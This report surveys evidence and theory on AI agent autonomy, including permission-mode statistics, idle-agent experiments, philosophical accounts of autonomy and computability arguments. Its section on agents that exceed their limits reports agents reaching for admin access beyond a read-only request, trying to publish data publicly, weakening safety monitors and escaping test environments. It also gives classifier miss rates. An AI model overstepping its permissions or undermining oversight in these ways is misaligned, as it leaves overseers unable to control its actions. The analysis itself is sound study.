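The best public evidence on how people use these settings is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. It uses two data sources. One is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who connect their own software to Claude. The sample covers thousands of products, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same run. The other is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, so most of the findings about autonomy come from there.

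The main measure is turn length, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

People also gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when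 something looks wrong. Some of the trend may be due to selection, because people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are probably keener on the product than those who don't.

Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

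Anthropic draws its main conclusion from the longest turns, which lengthened fairly steadily across model releases. If autonomy came purely from capability, these turns should get abruptly longer whenever a better model comes out and then level off until the next one. Anthropic suggests that several other factors contributed, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

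This is a reasonable argument for a modest claim. The curve is a seven-day average, and people don't all adopt a new model on the same day, so smoothing could have hidden some of the jumps. Better models may also be part of why people came to trust the agent. The longest turns got somewhat shorter from mid-January, which is arguably stronger evidence, because it would be odd to explain that by saying the models had become less capable. Anthropic points to a user base that doubled by mid-February, and to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

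The study also finds a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could mean that people had been supervising too closely, but it could also mean that the models had improved. Anthropic also compares its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a fast model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and then the comparison would show no overhang. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. An overhang seems likely, but nobody has measured its size.

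The data are also limited to one company's models, and Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software, where results are unusually easy to check. Claude classified the tasks and the level of human involvement, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying sessions. When they checked its work on other data, it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Turn length is also a rough proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn.

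### Figures since February

Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), avoids some of these problems by counting decisions and actions instead of minutes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions, or about eight when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning.

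A typical prompt from a novice in the subject set off five actions, and one from an expert set off twelve. Part of this gap comes from experts doing different work, but Anthropic still found about 9% more actions for each step up its five-point scale of expertise after controlling for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. This is better evidence than the smooth curve because it compares people using similar models and still finds that the agent did more between prompts for some than for others.

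Figures Anthropic released in August, when it changed the default mode, reflect less well on human supervision. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses the checks. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one harmless request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

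Anthropic was justifying a product decision, and the testers' own files were not at stake, so real users may do better than 13.6%. Even so, the official setting can be a poor guide to how involved a person is. If the user clicks "yes" to everything, an agent in Manual mode has nearly as much freedom as one with no checks. Feng and colleagues worry about such rubber-stamping at level 4. Involving the user less also doesn't have to mean removing the check. Auto mode needs less of the user's involvement than Manual mode, so it is more autonomous in the engineering sense, yet in the experiment it let through far fewer dangerous commands.

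Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action, which suggests that they do read the plans. A person who wants to stay in control may do better by reviewing the plan once than by approving each step separately.

OpenAI's data also suggest that agents are doing longer work unsupervised. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that coding agents inside the company completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Outside the company's research teams, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated work that would take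 a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the work would take, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data.

These figures can't show how much of the increase comes from better models and how much from people giving them more autonomy. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The agents also still needed people for the harder work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

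### Reading the setting from the code

If autonomy is a setting, it should be possible to find it in an agent's code without running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. They rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern the application's possible impact, which depends on the actions it can take and the environment it runs in. The other three concern oversight: how the developer has arranged the interactions between agents, how people stay involved, and how well anyone can see what the application is doing.

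Some of these settings take a single line of code. If a developer sets AutoGen's `human_input_mode` parameter to ALWAYS, the agent asks for a person's input after every step. With TERMINATE, the user helps decide when the agent stops, and with NEVER, the agent doesn't wait for anyone. Another flag determines whether code runs inside a sealed container or directly on the user's machine.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Seven got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, and eight got the highest for actions because they could run arbitrary code. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed most on how the agents interact (0.67) and on human involvement (0.65), and least on which actions an application could take (0.30), because developers often add their own tools that the standard flags don't show.

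Human involvement was harder to rate than the single parameter suggests. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that consults a person and others that work without asking, yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy rating on this attribute and GraphRAG got the lowest. Cihon and colleagues also wonder how to compare an agent that asks for approval after each mouse click with one that asks only after trying several ways of finding information. Someone inspecting the code can tell that a person is in the loop, but not whether that person reads the requests.

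The method did show that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default oversight settings. One exception was Composio, which consistently overrode the default and ran its code outside the protective container. The people who write a framework's defaults therefore set the autonomy of many agents that other people build.

### Agents that can't use their freedom

One objection to treating autonomy as a free choice is that it seems empty to call an agent highly autonomous if it is too weak to use its freedom. In 2023, AutoGPT had about as much freedom as anyone could give an agent, but it spent much of its time repeating itself. The OpenClaw agents that researchers watched in early 2026 were free to set their own schedules but hardly ever did.

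Zheng and colleagues build this idea into their scheme. An agent's capability sets an upper limit on the autonomy the company may allow it, so an agent that can only return results when someone calls it stays at the lowest level. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent would break this rule, because it can do almost nothing beyond arithmetic yet runs all day on its own without trouble. Zheng and colleagues seem to recognize this problem, since they also write that a less capable system may get more freedom "within a tightly constrained scope".

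It makes more sense to define the limit for an agent and a task together. A calculator can do sums unsupervised because it is good at them, but letting it write a market report unsupervised would be useless. An agent's capability at a job determines how much autonomy is worth granting, but people decide how much to grant, and they can grant too much, as AutoGPT's users did.

The objection is a bigger problem for attempts to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test called an assisted evaluation, in which the agent first works alone on a set of tasks. If it fails, it tries again with increasing help from a user until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round either because its developer designed it to wait for an approval that never comes or because it isn't good enough at the tasks. The resulting level looks the same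 in both cases, although only the first reflects a design decision about autonomy.

### Agents that exceed their limits

A strong agent raises the opposite problem, because it may do things nobody meant to allow. Anthropic gives two examples from its own offices. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. When an upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The auto mode classifier blocked both attempts. In each case, the agent was working on the request but went beyond it, as people often do.

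Other cases look more like an agent getting past the controls. EconoTimes, citing OpenAI's incident report of 20 October 2026, reports that two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by design, so one could say that an agent that escapes still has the autonomy its developers gave it and has misbehaved. That preserves the definition but is little help to anyone relying on the setting, who needs something to enforce the limit. An instruction in the prompt, such as "don't touch the billing system", works only if the model follows it. With a deny rule, the scaffold refuses to run the command whatever the model outputs, but the rule covers only what somebody thought of in advance.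 A classifier covers more but makes mistakes. Anthropic's missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers and, after improvements, 7% of a set of attacks that an outside firm had designed to defeat it.

People choose an agent's operational autonomy, but the limits they set work only as well as they are enforced, and a more capable agent will probably find more ways around them. This is one reason to test whether agents overstep their limits as well as how skilled they are. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" for agents. To get one, a developer would have to show that the agent behaves at its stated level of autonomy and no higher, and show this again after giving the agent a new tool.

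## Where an agent's goals come from

An agent can work unsupervised all night and still have only the goals its owner gave it. Permission modes and approval requests determine how closely people supervise it, not who sets its goals. Generative autonomy is the capacity to generate one's own goals. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, contrast it with "adjustable" autonomy, which is close to what this report calls operational autonomy. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, someone who takes detailed orders all day because she wants the salary has little operational autonomy, but she is still autonomous in the generative sense because taking the job was her own goal.

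### Goals and motivations

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines three nested classes in Z, a notation based on set theory for specifying software. An object is anything with a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to bring about in the world. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate goals.

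This makes "agent" a very broad term. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves that person's goal, and it becomes an object again when nobody has a use for it. Luck and d'Inverno mean that agents of this sort get their goals from somebody else. They don't think the cup has a goal in any psychological sense.

Unlike a goal, a motivation doesn't describe a state of the world to be achieved, but it can produce goals. Greed, for example, can give someone the goal of robbing a bank. A robot on a car production line might be motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Most of the time it would generate goals to do with fitting tyres, but it would generate the goal of recharging when its battery ran low, and of pausing when it was about to overheat.

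The later paper with Munroe describes each motivation by three values, (m, v, b), where m is the kind of motivation, v is its strength, and b is whether the strength is fixed. Suppose the robot's achievement motivation has a fixed strength of 0.5, while its hunger starts at 0.1 and rises as the battery drains. If the strongest motivation determines what the robot does, it fits tyres until hunger passes 0.5 and then goes to recharge. It picks whichever of its stored goals would do most to satisfy its motivations.

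This standard is easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low comes close to meeting it. If it did, it would be in the same class as a human being, because Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as all or nothing.

Luck and d'Inverno need this third class to avoid a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the cup's goal would come from the drinker, the drinker's from someone else, and so on. Each step needs an earlier agent that already has a goal, so the chain could never start. They conclude that some agents generate goals from motivations, which don't derive from anyone else's goals.

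The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish where the chain starts. The chain can start with the user, as when someone asks a coding agent to repair a program. A goal that nobody gave the agent can also come from a mistake rather than a motivation. An agent that misreads "archive the old invoices" as an instruction to delete them is pursuing a goal that no person had.

### One request and three kinds of choice

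Suppose the owner of a furniture shop gives an agent access to her email, order records and website, and writes, "Do something about the complaints over late deliveries."

The agent searches for the complaints, matches them to orders and finds that most involve one courier. These steps are subgoals, each chosen to fulfill the owner's request. Current agents choose subgoals in every run of the tool loop.

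The agent also has to interpret the request. The owner might want fewer late deliveries, or just fewer complaints. The agent could recommend another courier, put longer delivery times on the website, or remove the complaints form, which would fit the wording of her request but probably isn't what she wants. The agent is choosing what to aim for, but the choice has a right answer, or at least some wrong ones, because she meant something by the request.

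Current agents vary widely in how well they handle vague requests. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built folders of realistic public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing tables, and planted problems that an agent could find and fix. One prompt was "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine models, mostly small or old, mentioned at least one problem in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one in 87% of runs, but in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

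Finally, suppose the agent finishes with the couriers and starts compiling a history of the rocking chair, which its instructions don't cover and which serves no further purpose. It has now chosen a final goal. The owner can object, but she can't say the agent misunderstood her.

Ordinary products aren't built to set their own goals, though some come close. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that starts when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent then chooses its own task from built-in patrol and self-improvement routines, under a policy that rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

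### Eighteen runs without a task

Researchers have tested whether a model would choose a final goal by giving it no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent received its final response from each cycle as a private note in the next. It could store notes in a database and message a human operator, who answered briefly and didn't start conversations. It couldn't run code or affect anything outside the experiment.

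Szeider found three patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Runs | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok (1) |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Sonnet (2), Gemini (1), Grok (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Opus (3), Gemini (2), Sonnet (1), Grok (1) |

One of the o3 agents took up ant colonies and the search algorithms based on them, in which simulated ants mark good routes with pheromone. It proposed a negative pheromone to mark bad routes, wrote out the algorithm, analysed a toy case with two routes and wrote a simulation. Since it couldn't run the code, it worked through the program in text and found four bugs.

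A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes instead. It then decided to predict only the general type of action. An Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and went on to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after its run ended.

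GPT-5, o3 and Opus each stuck to one pattern across all three of their runs. By a rough calculation, that much agreement would occur by chance only a few percent of the time if the model made no difference. But the categories came from the same 18 runs they describe. Szeider also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, at or near zero, so repeated runs of one model should have been fairly similar anyway. Low temperature can't fully explain the agreement, though, because Grok's temperature was exactly zero and its three runs fell into three different patterns.

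It is less clear whether any of this was self-direction. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it "you must proactively choose what to explore". Exploring was therefore effectively the task, and an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying the prompt. Most of the prompt was about the agent's own situation, including its cycles, memories and operator, which may have suggested a subject for any model to explore.

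The operator's replies had some influence too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then picked emergence as its first topic. The Opus agent turned from Gödel to more empirical work after the operator questioned the connection it had drawn. The replies can't explain much about o3, which sent fewer than one message per run on average, compared with more than eight for Sonnet.

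Szeider's experiment is good evidence that models differ in what they choose when told to choose. In terms of the furniture shop, though, the agents were interpreting an extremely vague request. They were prompted to explore, and chose only the subject, ants.

### Later experiments with idle agents

Kozachek and Srivastava have since tried shorter prompts, also on ten models, again mostly small or old. They used three open-ended prompts: "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", and an instruction to explore and decide what to do. In 80.3% of these runs, the agent wrote no file and mostly opened and reread files until it ran out of turns or time. Only 18.7% of runs produced a piece of work or a self-chosen task, compared with 86.0% when the prompt asked for a short summary of the files. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. It had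 no way to ask anyone for one, so some runs that the study counted as inaction might have led to questions in a real office.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's study, it spent all three of its runs on inquiry. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it produced something in 32.2% of open-ended runs, typically by reading each file once, writing one summary and stopping. The prompts may explain some of this difference, and so may how each study measured activity. Szeider's agents could do little except write, and anything they wrote counted as behaviour.

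In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a scaffold that required a small model, Qwen3-4B, to propose a task at the start of each run and then carry it out. It proposed writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime number checker and several programs for recognising perfect squares. These are standard programming exercises, which Nachkov and colleagues say are common in the training data. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, and then proposed the same one again. It explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to.

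For *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study from MIT, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island. Each island had twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and each agent spent 30 hours there without a task. The agents built towers, climbed hills and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One used the cubes to draw a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive hourly sessions, deliberately choosing a new subject each time. Another accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart in memory of it.

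Nobody had suggested basketball or memorials, so the agents supplied those goals themselves, but the setup helped them keep having goals. In the main runs, a file in the agent's workspace contained the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The model frequently ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the software sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers also restarted the session every hour, because agents that ran for longer became less active and often fell into idle loops.

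Prompts that tell an agent it is free often suggest what it might do with its freedom. The default prompt in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world for language-model agents, tells the agents they have "no set goal" and then suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting.

Curiosity and boredom are motivations in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. Like greed, they can lead to goals that describe a state of the world, but they don't describe one themselves. Luck and colleagues also allow a designer to supply an agent's motivations, so the island agents have a good claim to be autonomous under their definition, even though some of the motivation was in a text file. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) sets a higher standard, arguing that current agents explore "stochastically" and that open-ended curiosity requires an agent to originate what it investigates. "Stochastically" seems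 too dismissive for some of what happened on the island. One agent got onto a ledge that had seemed too high, then removed a supporting block and tried again to find out how high it could climb. But it's still unclear who originated the curiosity.

### What stricter accounts demand

Philosophers have usually asked for more than the ability to come up with goals.

For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law. The agent must act on a principle because its own reason recognises that principle as binding on every rational being. Someone who acts from appetite or to please an authority follows a law from outside the will, even if the action is good. Choosing one's own projects is therefore neither sufficient for autonomy, since a person can do that on a whim, nor necessary, since a person can carry out someone else's request from duty. To apply this to a model that refuses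 a harmful request, one would have to know whether the model recognises a reason or reproduces a trained response, and the refusal looks the same in both cases.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account depends on desires about desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that want. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse. Frankfurt's standard requires an agent to act on a desire it wants to be moved by, whatever that desire is for. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) lists a view of this type as "procedural" autonomy and notes that some critics find it insufficient because it ignores the content of a person's values.

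OpenClaw's editable personality file seems suited to this, but an edit to that file shows a higher-order desire only if the agent already has desires, and its own reports are poor evidence of that. Szeider had all six models rate the 18 runs on a ten-point scale of conscious experience. Each model took over a finished transcript and answered as if the history were its own. Grok gave its own transcripts the lowest score, 1, and gave Sonnet's an average of 9.3. The scale measures experience rather than desire, but when a model's account of itself depends so much on whose transcript it is given, its statements about what it wants can't establish whether it has desires.

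The theory of biological autonomy starts from living things instead of from reasons. An organism's parts keep wearing out, and its activity rebuilds the organisation that makes the activity possible. For example, a bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar keeps it able to swim. On this account, an agent must act in ways that help maintain its own existence, but it doesn't need to think. A machine is not an agent by this standard if people build, power and repair it for their own purposes.

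In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build language-model agents that would at least partly meet this standard. They released six agents, based on OpenClaw, onto the internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent started with $600, every model call used up some of its balance, and running out counted as death. The agents published essays, composed music and looked for ways to earn money. None earned enough to survive, so in May the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. In June, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5.

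Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model which is good at solving problems people give it is much weaker at finding the problems it must solve to keep itself going. They also blame the internet, since accounts and payment systems assume a human user. Even an agent that covered its own costs would only partly meet the biological standard, because its need for money, unlike a bacterium's need for food, was a rule the researchers wrote and could have removed.

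Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use "autonomy" in another sense in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has perceived and learned. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear is more autonomous than one that follows a fixed route, even though both have the same goal and neither chose it.

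The island agents do rather well by this measure. After their 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave them specific tasks and compared them with new agents that had the same model but empty notes. When the task was to get objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the new ones 3.5. Six of the agents had discovered that a block goes much higher when thrown during a jump, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. When the researchers deleted this discovery from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the peak instead of one. Another note had hurt performance. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and its towers improved once the researchers removed this belief.

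### Whose goals are they?

What a model chooses to do when it has no task depends partly on its training, which a developer controlled. One could therefore say that the goals belong to the developer and the model only passes them on. The usual reply is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Adewumi and colleagues, who argue against fully autonomous AI, accept that both shape human goals. If an outside cause disqualified a goal, nobody would have goals of their own, and Luck and d'Inverno's regress would never end.

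I find the reply convincing up to a point. Another problem with the objection is that a developer can cause a disposition without intending it. Presumably OpenAI didn't intend o3 to study ants, and the makers of Qwen3-4B didn't intend it to write leap-year checkers. The objection is stronger where the developer did intend the disposition. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 turned to projects because training gave them a strong bias towards completing tasks. A model that invents work for itself because its developer rewarded finished work is doing something quite close to what the developer wanted.

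The reply removes a reason for denying that models have their own goals, but it doesn't show that they have any. A person's motives usually survive a change of instructions. Someone who loves gardening still loves it after being told to spend a day doing the accounts. If a model's apparent motive vanishes when a sentence in the prompt changes, it is a much weaker candidate for a goal of the model's own.

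The OpenLife experiment shows signs of this. The default prompt told the agents, "You have no independent goals". In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed that line, along with a habit of staying silent when idle, and described the agents as artificial life. The share of the agents' messages sent when no one had written to them in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply. The researchers made other changes around the same time and say they can't cleanly separate the effects.

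Some dispositions seem to belong to the model. Kozachek and Srivastava found larger differences between models than between prompts, and the models that produced the most in an almost empty folder were largely the same ones that produced the most among realistic records, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This is evidence of a stable readiness to act, which is different from a stable aim. To find an aim, researchers would have to test one model in many settings, with prompts that discourage exploring and prompts that encourage it, and see whether it kept returning to the same ends even when doing so left it worse off. Opus turned to philosophy in all three of its runs with Szeider, but Szeider gave it the same prompt each time, asking it to explore.

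## Whether self-directing systems differ in kind from responding ones

Even if no current agent has a final goal of its own, an agent that works all night might still differ in kind from a chatbot that answers and stops. People who argue about this tend to use "self-directing" loosely, for any system that prompts itself, starts itself or picks its own goals, and "responding" for any system that does none of these.

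Two sorts of thing differ in kind if one has a property that the other lacks, and that property explains much else about them. Whales differ in kind from cod because whales are mammals, and from that we can predict that they have lungs and warm blood and feed their young milk. Large and small dogs differ only in degree, because there are dogs of every size in between. A sharp line between two groups isn't enough to make them differ in kind. Every book has either an even or an odd number of words, but nobody could predict anything else about a book from that.

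### What one pass can compute

The most precise argument for a difference in kind comes from the theory of computation:

1. Some problems need too many successive steps for a language model to solve them in one pass.
2. The same model can solve them if its output goes back in as input.
3. Self-directing systems feed their output back in this way, and responding systems don't.
4. So the two sorts of system differ in what they can compute.

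The first premise follows from the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and one pass through them produces one token. A longer prompt gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a single pass as a "shallow circuit", which can be very wide but has a fixed depth.

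Suppose someone lines up five objects, reads out a long list of moves, each of which is one of 60 permitted rearrangements, and asks where each object ends up. Every move acts on the result of the one before. A solver with a fixed number of layers could save time by combining the moves in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. But the number of rounds would still grow with the list, and the solver would eventually run out of layers. It could solve the problem at any length if it wrote down the order of the objects after each move.

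He and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem, with lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that wrote out the intermediate results answered correctly at every length. When the researchers erased these results just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, which is one in 60. Models trained to answer immediately did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Models with more layers could handle longer lists before this happened.

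*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much computational power a transformer gains from a given number of intermediate steps. In the table, n is the input length.

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | A small class of problems that doesn't include imitating every finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal conditions, such as a turnstile) |
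| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Imitating any finite-state machine |
| About n² | The one-way street problem as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

In symbols, let CoT(t) be the problems a transformer can solve with t intermediate steps, and TIME(t) the problems a simple computer can solve in t steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

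TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left-hand side means that each token of working can do the job of one step of a simple computer.

The limits in the table rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory. The positive results concern a slightly idealised transformer with the best possible weights, which a real model may never learn. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for the number of steps in the last row would probably take too much computation to be practical.

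Real models depend heavily on their written working. He and colleagues tested open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and erasing the working lowered their accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, because the model could still find the answer among them, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing everything. The drop doesn't prove that the steps were necessary, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems, and a model trained to write out its working may simply do badly when that working is removed.

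A model with a limited context window can receive only a finite number of different prompts, so if it always gives the same output for the same prompt, it is equivalent to a finite-state machine. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) asked whether an external feedback loop is "merely useful" or lets the system compute more. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a memory that stores pieces of text under names. A program takes the next prompt from the memory, sends it to the model, looks for instructions such as "store 1 here" in the output, and carries them out. With the right set of prompts, this system can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough time and memory. The model's weights stayed the same, and the program around it did only simple pattern matching so that it couldn't do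 the hard part of the computation itself.

The first two premises are well supported, but the third is false, because chatbots also take their own output as input, one token at a time. A chatbot that reasons at length before answering has all the power listed in the table, even without tools or timers.

The same goes for universal computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate memory and the pattern matching. They used a single prompt to make Gemini 1.5 Pro follow 2,027 rules that together simulate the same universal machine, and it applied every rule correctly. Their method differs somewhat from ordinary text generation because the model reads a short window that moves along a very long string, and the software adds each output to the far end, where the window will reach it later. Something outside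 the model has to store that string, so one could argue that the method still uses external memory. But the software around the model does even less than in the earlier experiment, and the setup doesn't resemble an agent with tools.

There is a sharp mathematical distinction between systems that answer at once and systems that write out as many steps as the problem needs. Chatbots and agents can both be of either type. Suppose an assistant decides for itself when to run, makes three model calls about each new email, and gets only a "yes" or "no" from each. Any constant number of such passes is provably still a shallow computation. On a hard enough problem in one of those emails, this assistant would do worse than a chatbot that can write out its reasoning.

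An agent can usually take more steps than a chatbot. Its run can last for hours, and its notes can hold more than a context window, but this is only a difference in degree. Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking neither system is universal.

### The payroll program

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines autonomous agents in order to distinguish them from ordinary programs. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later. The agenda can count as the agent's own even if a designer supplied it.

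They contrast an agent with a payroll program. One could say that the program senses the world through its input and acts on it through its output. But its output doesn't normally affect what it senses later, and it doesn't act over time. It runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. This suggests a second argument for a difference in kind:

1. An agent keeps acting over time, and its actions change its later input.
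2. An ordinary program takes an input, produces an output and stops.
3. Self-directing AI systems are like the agent, and chatbots are like the payroll program.
4. So they differ in kind.

The requirement to act over time is hard to apply because even always-on agents are idle most of the time, like the payroll program between runs. Franklin and Graesser count as an agent a program called Sumpy, which tidies a computer's files and has a component that puts it to sleep when the computer is busy. So an agent may stop for a while, but it seems it must then pick up where it left off, in a world that its earlier actions have changed.

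A chatbot doesn't fit the description of an ordinary program very well either, because its output keeps shaping its later input in a long conversation. Each reply goes into the next prompt and affects what the user types next. Even a payroll program could stop fitting the description if it checked the company's bank balance before each payday, since its earlier payments would have lowered the balance.

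Franklin and Graesser also require that an agent not need anyone else to feed it input or use its output. This would exclude the chatbot, which needs a user for both. But then the absence of a person, rather than the feedback, separates the two systems.

Feedback without a person explains several differences between agents and chatbots. A user can ignore a chatbot's mistake, but when an agent's mistake goes into its own next prompt, later steps build on it, as AutoGPT's users found. The same loop lets an agent notice an error message and correct itself. It also means somebody has to decide when the agent should stop, which is hardly a problem for a system that always stops after one reply.

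A thermostat also has this sort of feedback. It heats the room, senses the warmer air and switches off. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat counts as an agent on their definition. They expect the definition to fail in borderline cases because, in their view, only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. If feedback over time defines a kind, that kind is broad enough to include thermostats, bacteria and people, so belonging to it can't be what makes an overnight coding agent seem new.

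### Nobody in between

Perhaps the absence of a person is the important property after all:

1. When a chatbot answers, nothing happens until someone reads the answer and decides what to do.
2. When an agent requests an action, software carries it out with no person in between.
3. A person in between can catch a mistake before it does any harm, so this property explains a lot about a system's effects.
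4. So agents differ in kind from chatbots.

The third premise is hard to dispute. The first is mostly true, but an answer can frighten someone or change their vote just by being read. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who study agency in terms of cause and effect, point out that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it talks only to its developers or to millions of users. A chatbot with a large audience can have more influence than an agent that tidies one person's files, even though a person reads everything the chatbot produces.

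The second premise depends on the permission settings, which a user can change halfway through a run. It would be odd if changing them made the system a different kind of system. A car doesn't become a different kind of machine when its owner releases the handbrake, although the change may matter more than anything else about the car if it's parked on a hill.

Sorting systems by whether a person checks their output before it takes effect also misclassifies some of them. An ordinary payroll program can pay thousands of people without anybody looking at the individual payments, yet nobody would call it self-directing. A coding agent whose user checks every edit would count as responding, even though it prompts itself at each step.

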